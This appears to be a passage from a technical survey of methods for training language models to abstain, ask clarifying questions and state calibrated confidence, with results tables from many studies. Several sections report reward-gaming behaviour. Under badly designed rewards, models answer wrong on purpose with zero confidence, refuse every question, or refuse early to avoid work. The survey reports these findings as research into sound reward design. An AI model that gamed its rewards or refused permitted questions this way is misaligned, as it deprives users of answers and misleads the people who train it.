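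A simple equation fits most of the results:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and *u* is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points (8.3 × 0.5). In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question, so learning unknown facts about where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded an organisation.

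Later work suggests how this spreads. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sun and colleagues showed that a model that has just learned the answer to a new factual question becomes more likely to produce the words of that answer in unrelated contexts.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43% to 62% at the early stopping point and stayed there after 50 passes. But the model attempted only 59% of the questions, so out of every 100 it got about 36 right instead of 43, and about 22 wrong instead of 57.

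This evidence comes from one model and short factual answers, but the precaution is easy to take, and Meta took it when choosing fine-tuning examples for Llama 3. R-Tuning's "unsure" examples look risky given this evidence, since each contains a correct answer the model failed to give. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained for a single pass, which probably limited the harm.

### Preference pairs

Example responses show a model what to do without showing it what to avoid. Preference training supplies both. In DPO, each training example has a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l*, and training reduces the quantity

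−log σ(β[log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))])

where π is the probability that the model now gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. The quantity falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence.

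Cheng and colleagues used preference pairs to reduce needless refusals. They fine-tuned the model on half of their examples, then collected its responses to the other half. In the pairs, they ranked a right answer above the refusal sentence for questions the model could answer, and the refusal sentence above a wrong answer for questions it could not.

| Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA | Right answers | Correct refusals | Total |
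|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Example responses | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Preference pairs | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

Training on preference pairs restored the correct answers that had been lost, but the model made fewer correct refusals. The ranking reversed on a harder set of questions, three-quarters of which the model did not know. There, the model trained only on examples scored 69.9% in total, compared with 66.5% for the model trained with pairs. Preference training had made the model more likely to answer, which is less useful when it doesn't know most of the answers.

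### Judging a question by how the conversation ends

For preference pairs to teach a model to ask questions, the person or program choosing between responses must be able to recognise a good question. Raters who see one reply at a time may not recognise one, as an earlier section described. In their work on future conversation turns, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the conversation continue before choosing between responses.

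Suppose three people ask "Who played Annie?" with three different films in mind. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 1/3. Asking "Which film do you mean?" lets the model answer each person separately, and scores 2/3 if it gets two of them right. Asking "Are you asking about a film?" doesn't tell the model which film each person means, so it scores no better than a direct answer.

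The method automates this comparison:

1. Take a question for which human annotators have found one or more valid answers, and create a simulated user for each answer.
2. Have the model write six possible clarifying questions.
3. Let each simulated user reply to each question.
4. Have a second model give a final answer to each user.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted.
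6. Train the first model with DPO to prefer higher-scoring questions.

To teach the model whether to ask for clarification, the researchers added a direct answer to the six candidates and chose it in any tie.

The questions came from real Google searches. For the initial fine-tuning, GPT-4 wrote about 4,000 clarifying questions for searches where humans had listed the possible answers and another 4,000 for searches where Llama 2 had listed them. The test used 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 valid answers each on average. The scores below are F1, which here measures how well a model's answers match the full set its users wanted.

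| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, several samples | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks: example questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks: pairs chosen by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks: pairs chosen by how the conversation ends | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask: pairs chosen by how the conversation ends | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

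The ordinary reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Ranking questions by how the conversation ended beat ranking them with that model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The same starting model produced both sets of preference pairs, so the difference comes from how the researchers ranked the questions.

Some of the overall benefit of asking may be artificial, because each simulated user had access to the answer it was supposed to be seeking. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but the remaining replies could still include hints that no real user could give. Such hints might explain why F1 rose even on unambiguous questions, from 25 when Llama 2 answered directly to 38 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues instead take this rise as a sign that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general.

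The method taught models what to ask much better than when to ask. Given the choice, the Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time. Its decisions matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was somewhat better at the more useful task of recognising unambiguous questions that it could answer correctly.

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the choice between asking a question and answering directly. Its method, action-based contrastive self-training, uses preference pairs in which one response asks and the other answers. The rejected response answers if the person in the original conversation asked a question, and asks if that person answered. During training, the model also writes its own response. If it makes the wrong choice, its response becomes the rejected one. If it makes the right choice,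 a simulated user continues the conversation, which becomes the preferred example only if it ends in an acceptable answer.

One test used questions about company accounts, such as "What were the total liabilities of IMFT?", with a table covering 2018 and 2019. After ordinary fine-tuning on 50 conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the 2019 figure. After contrastive training on the same conversations, it asked which year the user meant and then gave the right figure for 2018.

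On a score that weights asking and answering equally, the contrastive method reached 82 with 50 conversations, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 69. With 250 conversations, the scores were 90 and 87, so the advantage was largest when data were scarce. Standard DPO, with pairs that preferred a stronger model's response to a weaker one's, scored only 59 with 50 conversations. The contrast between asking and answering evidently mattered more than the use of pairs. The contrastive method worked less well on questions about reading passages, where its score for choosing whether to ask or answer stayed between 51 and 53.

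### Choosing a method

Suppose a model invents a child's weight in 60 of 100 dosing requests that omit it. The developer should first add an instruction to ask for a missing weight, then rerun the test along with 100 complete requests. If the model almost never invents a weight and still answers the complete requests, the developer can stop there.

If the model ignores the instruction or asks for something irrelevant, it needs example responses. The examples should vary in wording, include some complete requests, and contain no facts the model doesn't know.

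A model that has learned to ask for a child's weight before giving a dose may start asking even when the parent has already given it. Preference pairs are best suited to this kind of problem, where the model can both ask and answer but chooses badly between them. The developer can prefer the question when the weight is missing and the answer when it is present. If several questions seem reasonable, the developer can simulate conversations to find out which one leads to the right dose.

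Preference pairs become less useful as the model changes, because its new mistakes stop resembling the rejected responses. In the accounts test, letting the model write fresh responses during training raised its score for choosing between asking and answering from 75 to 81, even without simulated conversations. This method is already close to reinforcement learning, which a later section compares directly with imitation in *Abstain-R1*. A developer likely needs full reinforcement learning if the model handles the same request well on some attempts and badly on others, even after another round of pairs. If the model never handles the request well, reinforcement learning has no good responses to strengthen, and the developer should go back to the example responses.

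## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence and marking what is inferred

Ordinary RLVR rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-supported answer. A developer can instead require the model to state its confidence with every answer, and base the reward on both that confidence and whether the answer is correct. This works only if the scoring rule gives the highest expected reward for stating confidence accurately.

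### A score that favours the true probability

Suppose a model gives an answer with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by their squared error. Written so that higher is better, the Brier score is

1 − (*y* − *c*)²

If the true probability of being right is *p*, the model earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² with probability *p* and 1 − *c*² with probability 1 − *p*. The average is

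*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

The reported confidence *c* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *c* equals *p* and lowers the score otherwise. Reporting the true probability therefore scores best. For a true probability of 0.6:

| Reported confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
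| 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.0975 | 0.6375 |

The exaggerated report gains about 0.16 when the answer is right but loses about 0.54 when it is wrong. Without the squaring, the rule would be 1 − |*y* − *c*|, and a report of 0.6 would average 0.52 while a report of 0.95 would average 0.59, so the model would learn to exaggerate. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability earns the highest average score. Grading doesn't require *p*, only a check of whether each answer was right.

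### Why deliberate mistakes must not pay

When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can earn a full point by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, which is more than the 0.76 for an honest attempt. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward alone. The model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of maths and reading questions.

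The best-known remedy is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed it at MIT. It adds a point for a correct answer to the squared-error penalty:

*y* − (*y* − *c*)²

A right answer given with confidence *c* now earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², which is never below zero, and a wrong one earns −*c*², which is never above zero. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². When *p* is 0.6, the model earns 0.36 on average for reporting 0.6 and about 0.24 for reporting 0.95. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns nothing. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence.

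If the reward weights the squared error twice as heavily as correctness, an honest report earns 2*p*² − *p* on average. This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately answering hard questions wrong. Tan and colleagues observed this on reading questions from which they had removed some of the sources. Accuracy was 63% on easy questions and 21% on hard ones after training for correctness alone, but 53% and 10% with the doubled penalty. With RLCR's reward, it was 63% and 20%.

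A sound formula doesn't guarantee good training, though. Another of their rewards also removes any gain from deliberate mistakes, but training with it gave 33% accuracy on the easier problems in one maths set, compared with 53% when rewarding only correctness.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving correctness more weight than RLCR does. Near zero, *p*² is almost flat, so a model that fails a question and admits it gains only 0.0001 in reward by raising its chance of success from 0 to 1%. If correctness earns two points instead of one, the same improvement adds about 0.01.

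### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from some questions so that difficulty varied widely. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

They compared it with a model trained by ordinary RLVR, and with the same model plus a classifier, a second large model they trained to predict whether each answer was right. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. Separation is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The unfamiliar tasks were six other sets of questions on trivia, maths, science and common sense.

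| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks | Separation, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

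The RLVR model's figures are what a model would get by always claiming 100% confidence, since 63% accuracy leaves a gap of 37 points. It is a weak baseline because it was never trained to state its confidence. The classifier is a fairer comparison, and RLCR beat it by only a few points of calibration error, though without needing to run a second model.

Training on 15,000 maths problems gave similar results. On maths, RLCR cut calibration error from 26 to 10 points, while accuracy slipped from 72.9% to 72.7%. On unfamiliar tasks, calibration error fell from 49 to 25 points and accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%. The classifier was better at separating right from wrong maths answers, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues matched the classifier's score by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks then fell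 to 43.8%.

The reward accounted for most of the improvement. When the researchers merely asked the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 37 to 34 points. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 3 to 9 points, and its responses became less than half as long.

This kind of training changes how confidently a model states its mistakes more than how many it makes. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training made a model uncertain when it was wrong, where before it had been confident. That reduces confident fabrication even if accuracy stays the same, and it lets a developer withhold answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

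### One confidence for every answer

A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping users tell its good answers from its bad ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question has zero calibration error. A reward of one minus the Brier score favors models that separate likely answers from unlikely ones. The 60% model would average 0.76, while one that correctly reported 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half would average 0.85. This reward also discourages hedging everything, because a report of 50% always scores 0.75, whereas a model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% averages about 0.95.

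Even with such a reward, a model may keep stating high confidence after training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before calibration training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does. If a model reports 95% in 99 of 100 attempts at a question it usually gets wrong, training can rarely reward it for a lower figure, such as 30%, that would score better.

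They then reran RLCR and four other methods on Qwen3-8B, training on maths and testing on eight maths sets and eight sets of other questions. One of the four was DCPO, which trains accuracy and calibration separately. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, arguing that improving accuracy and improving calibration push a model's weights in conflicting directions.

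| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 34.4 points | 45.4% | 46.9 points |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 31.5 points | 43.9% | 51.5 points |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14.5 points | 44.0% | 31.2 points |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 12.2 points | 44.0% | 32.4 points |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.6 points | 45.7% | 18.2 points |

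The rerun confirms that RLCR improves calibration without reducing accuracy. DCPO did slightly better on maths and slightly worse elsewhere, so separating the two aims brought no clear advantage. On unfamiliar subjects, both methods left a gap of more than 30 points between confidence and accuracy. RLCR's confidence also changed too little with difficulty. Between an easier and a harder maths set, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

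Wang and colleagues report that RLCR lowered calibration error during training without improving separation. In their final results, however, separation on the maths tests was higher after RLCR (0.82) than before any training (0.72).

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning that gives the model practice with the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
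2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result of that response (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one.
3. The developer picks equal numbers of responses for each target value.
4. The model learns the target confidence from every response, but imitates the reasoning only in right ones.

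This improved calibration and separation for all five methods, on maths and other subjects. But CalibSFT alone lowered separation on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61, so it works better as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a replacement for it.

The target in step 2 mixes two quantities that *CALIBER* (2026) treats separately: the model's chance of solving the question, which is all it can estimate before reasoning, and the chance that its particular answer is right, which it can estimate afterwards. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was usually modestly better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand, with the largest gains in maths. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a third source, the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

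### Confidence that reflects commitment more than evidence

A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with the evidence behind its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". If stated confidence measured only the chance of being right, it should predict this decision about as well as it predicts correctness.

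In four models that answered without written reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by up to 0.26 on the separation scale. The probability that a model assigned to its chosen option mostly showed no such gap, and it separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did (0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68). When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that these probabilities could explain, the remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

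Studies of models' internal workings support this. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model forms its stated confidence after answering and draws little on the signals that produced the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small set of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), adding or suppressing confidence-related phrases in the reasoning also changed the confidence that models reported.

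Kumaran tested off-the-shelf models. Training with a reward based on correctness should tie stated confidence more closely to the evidence, and RLCR's higher separation suggests that it does so to some extent. But training models to state their confidence accurately may not work, especially with small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to base its stated confidence on how consistently it answered. The version specified in advance failed, and only a variant devised afterwards worked.

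### From numbers to words

Few people want a percentage after every sentence of a long answer. Words such as "probably" read better but are harder to score, because the grader must first decide what probability they convey.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, avoided this problem by scoring the predictions a reader could make from the text. They called a model calibrated if its answers let readers make well-calibrated predictions about related questions. For instance, a doctor who reads a model's case notes should be able to judge how likely each diagnosis is.

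The training had two steps. First, a base model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one band as the answer and 5% gave another, the summary would express that split. The base model then learned to write such summaries directly. In the second step, a stand-in for the user read the text and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct answer, about −0.5 for a probability of 0.6 and −4.6 for 0.01.

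A logarithmic score would be risky in RLCR. A model with a 60% chance of success that reported its confidence honestly would average slightly less than zero, so it would get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. Band and colleagues avoided this problem because their reward depends on the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer, which a misleading text can only lower. They trained Llama 2 7B and found it about as accurate as models trained for factual accuracy but much better calibrated. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies, neither of which was in the training data.

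Newer work mostly matches wording to the model's internal uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 5,654 trivia questions. They measured confidence in each response as the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. Six of nine gives a confidence of about 0.67, which corresponds to "likely" on a scale based on how people interpret such words. On this scale, "possible" covers 0.40 to 0.55 and "certain" covers anything above 0.90. A second model added the matching word to the response, and the original model was trained on the result.

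Faithfulness is the match between how sure a response sounds and how consistently the model gives it. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a model that always sounds equally sure scores about 0.5. A 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points on three sets of questions.

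An answer can be worded faithfully and still be false. A model that gives the same wrong date in all ten attempts would learn to call it "certain". This training therefore exposes guesses that change between attempts, but it can leave a consistent fabrication sounding as confident as before, or more so. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) still defends faithful wording as a worthwhile second aim, arguing that developers may never eliminate false answers entirely.

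*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) splits the task in two. Reinforcement learning first teaches the model to give each sentence a number that faithfully expresses its confidence. Another model then replaces the numbers with suitable phrases, so a developer can change the style without repeating the training. The method, RLMF, also asks the model to judge how faithful its own numbers are, and gives more weight to good attempts where this judgment is accurate. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets.

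| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 55% |
| With Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.67 | 38% |
| With reinforcement learning but no self-judgment | 0.51 | 59% |
| With RLMF | 0.83 | 57% |
| With RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, prompted to express uncertainty | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to express uncertainty | 0.70 | 78% |

The small model became more faithful than the two large ones but was still wrong much more often. The value of the self-judgment is less certain. It raised faithfulness by 63% for Qwen3-8B, where plain reinforcement learning had failed, but only from 0.77 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also weakened the link between the Llama model's internal confidence and its accuracy, raising the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.26. Human judges preferred the rewritten wording to that of Eikema and colleagues' method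 at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context.

Expressing confidence in words loses information, even when the words are well chosen. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that readers differ substantially in how they interpret hedges. Wang and colleagues tried RLCR with only three labels (low, medium and high) and found that separation on maths fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Graders add another source of error. Che and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge model sometimes gives a hedged answer credit it doesn't deserve, the score no longer exactly favours honest reports.

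### Recalled, taken from a source, or inferred

A user who wants to check a claim needs to know where it came from as well as how confident the model is. The user can't work out the origin from the confidence level, because an inference can be nearly certain, such as converting 30 pounds to 13.6 kilograms, and a model may recall an obscure ingredient with little confidence.

Suppose the parent asking about sorbitol sends a photo of the front of the syrup bottle, which doesn't list the inactive ingredients. A model could label each claim in its reply, and a grader could check each label differently.

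| Label | Claim | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from a source | "Your bottle contains 160 mg per 5 mL." | Does the photograph show this figure? |
| Recalled | "Children's Tylenol contains sorbitol." | Is it true, and does the model repeat it without the photograph? |
| Inferred | "Your syrup may contain sorbitol too." | Does the reply give the grounds, and do they support this conclusion? |

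A model can be given a source and still not use it. *Knowledization* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling individual claims, distinguishes between having a source available and having one that supports the claim. A grader can test whether the model used a source by editing it. If the photograph now shows 100 mg per 5 mL and the model still attributes 160 mg to it, the figure probably came from memory. "Recalled" is the hardest label to verify, because a grader can't easily tell whether a model memorised a fact or pieced it together from related ones.

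The reward would have to score both the claims and their labels. If it only punished false claims less when they were labelled "inferred", a model could reduce its penalties by giving every claim that label. A developer could guard against this by including some claims that a supplied document plainly states and scoring "inferred" as wrong for those.

There is little evidence that such training works. The closest experiments label claims by confidence instead of origin. Tan and colleagues describe another group's method, which attaches a confidence to each sentence and rewards that confidence according to whether a judge finds the sentence correct. *It's All Training* (2026) trained models on synthetic reasoning that marked individual claims as confident or uncertain. In models with more than about 300 million parameters, reasoning with mostly uncertain markers led to less accurate answers,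 as it should. But this comparison counted markers across a whole piece of reasoning, so it doesn't show that the marker on any particular claim was right.

*FactAppeal* (2025) comes closer to labelling where claims come from. It trained models to find factual claims in news articles and tag any source cited for each one. A similar tagger could help to grade an assistant's labels, but it would only identify the source that the text cites, which may not be where the assistant got the claim.

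A model's own labels may be unreliable even when it has the relevant information. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found that researchers could estimate the strength of the evidence for a medical claim from a model's internal states, but not from the grade the model stated. For some labels, a separate program that reads those states might therefore be more reliable than asking the model.

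## Rewarding a model for declining to answer

A developer can reward a model directly for abstaining when it is unsure, instead of asking it to report its confidence. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. By the threshold formula from an earlier section, abstaining then gives a higher expected score than answering whenever the chance of being right is below one half. Training with this reward has made some models usefully cautious, but it has also led others to refuse every question.

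### Right, wrong or "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) combined this three-way reward with GRPO. Suppose a model attempts a question twice, abstaining the first time and fabricating an answer the second. If everything except a right answer scores −1, the two attempts tie and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward they score 0 and −1, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the second attempt had been right, the abstention would have scored below average and become less likely.

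They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. In the best-known result, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG with retrieved documents fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Three judge models gave similar figures. The average results across all four question sets were weaker.

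| Average of four sets | Wrong: before training | Wrong: right-or-wrong reward | Wrong: three-way reward | Right: before training | Right: right-or-wrong reward | Right: three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 54.1% | 47.7% | 18.8% | 37.7% | 52.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama, without | 53.1% | 63.3% | 20.5% | 32.1% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen, with documents | 46.5% | 50.1% | 14.6% | 38.6% | 47.9% | 37.6% |
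| Qwen, without | 61.4% | 70.6% | 12.9% | 22.7% | 28.6% | 18.6% |

Wrong answers fell by at least 60% in every case, but right answers increased only for Llama with documents. The right-or-wrong reward is the fairer comparison because it shows what the same training could have achieved without abstention. The share of right answers was 6 to 10 points lower with the three-way reward than with the right-or-wrong reward.

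Training with the three-way reward also beat several baselines, including R-Tuning. For that baseline, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught the model to say "I don't know" if none was right. When given documents, the R-Tuned Llama still got 48.8% of questions wrong on average. On GSM8K's school maths problems, the R-Tuned model abstained 91% of the time, while the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 2.7% of the time and got slightly more right than before training. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward fabricated nearly every answer.

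### How much an abstention should earn

If an abstention earns *a* points instead of 0, answering scores higher on average when the chance of being right is above

(1 + *a*) / 2

Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* on CRAG with Llama.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
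| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They concluded that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best. But they scored the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0, so the scoring favored the model trained with that reward. If an abstention is worth half a point to users, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. A developer has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, since that can't be determined by an experiment like this.

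*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B. The models answered medical exam questions from MedMCQA, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45% / 49% / 7% | 65% / 27% / 7% |
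| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Jha and colleagues report that rewards from −0.25 to 0.3, which they call moderate, reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but the table doesn't support this. Granite abstained on every question at 0.3. For Qwen, only 0.3 brought errors clearly below their starting level, and right answers fell by 17 percentage points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could be off by ten points, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise.

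How a model is trained before reinforcement learning can matter more than the reward for abstaining. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions after reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers first fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, it abstained on only 7% with the same reward.

On competition maths, Granite almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to strengthen. The trained model got 66% of questions right and 34% wrong, and declined none. In another run, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite before reinforcement learning on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It then got 35% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 39%. Per 100 questions, that was 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones than in the first run.

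### Fitting the reward to the question

In theory, a fixed reward for abstaining is enough because a model's chance of success already varies from question to question. But it can teach the model to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer. Three methods adjust the incentive during training to try to prevent this.

*KARL* describes an "abstention trap" in GRPO training. Early on, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and GRPO favours abstaining in all of them. In one run with the three-way reward and 64 questions per batch, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question. All its attempts then scored the same, so it stopped learning.

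KARL's reward for abstaining depends on the rest of the group:

reward for abstaining = −1 if any attempt is right, +1 if none is

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this rule and the other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages the model to keep trying to answer. In the second, every question uses the rule. When the first stage gave credit only for right answers on all questions, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

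| Natural Questions | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% |

KARL kept more right answers than the three-way reward but also gave more wrong ones. For Qwen, it added 14 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so the three-way model scores higher if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. Lucky guesses may partly explain the difference. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of eight attempts will be right 57% of the time, and KARL's rule then penalizes abstaining.

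**How many attempts succeed?** *TIAR*, by Pan and colleagues, keeps the three-way reward but adjusts the advantage of each abstention after GRPO has calculated it:

new advantage = old advantage + *s*(1 − 2*p̂*)

Here *p̂* is the share of right answers among the attempts that gave an answer, and *s* is the strength of the adjustment, set to 1. Suppose one of eight attempts is right, five are wrong and two abstain. The right answer has an advantage of 2.12 and each abstention has 0.71. TIAR raises each abstention's advantage to 1.37 and leaves the right answer's unchanged, so the one success is reinforced as strongly as before. Adjusting the reward for abstaining instead would have shifted the group's average and standard deviation and cut the right answer's advantage to 1.54.

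The idea is neat, but the evidence for it is thin. Pan and colleagues trained once with each method, on 656 questions for 20 updates. On AbstentionBench, TIAR with Llama had a higher F1 than the three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets. If each comparison were a coin flip, TIAR would come out ahead on at least 17 about 36% of the time. It had higher accuracy on 11 of 24 test sets.

**How often did an earlier version succeed?** Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent, a model that looks things up in several steps before it answers. Such an agent can save itself the work by refusing early. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal

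1 − *p*^γ

where *p* is how often a version trained without any reward for refusing had answered that question correctly, with a floor of 0.05. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage more attempts. With γ at 1, refusing pays when *p* is below 0.5, but with γ at 0.2 it pays only below about 0.25. A further correction lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected across a batch, and raises it when the agent refuses less often.

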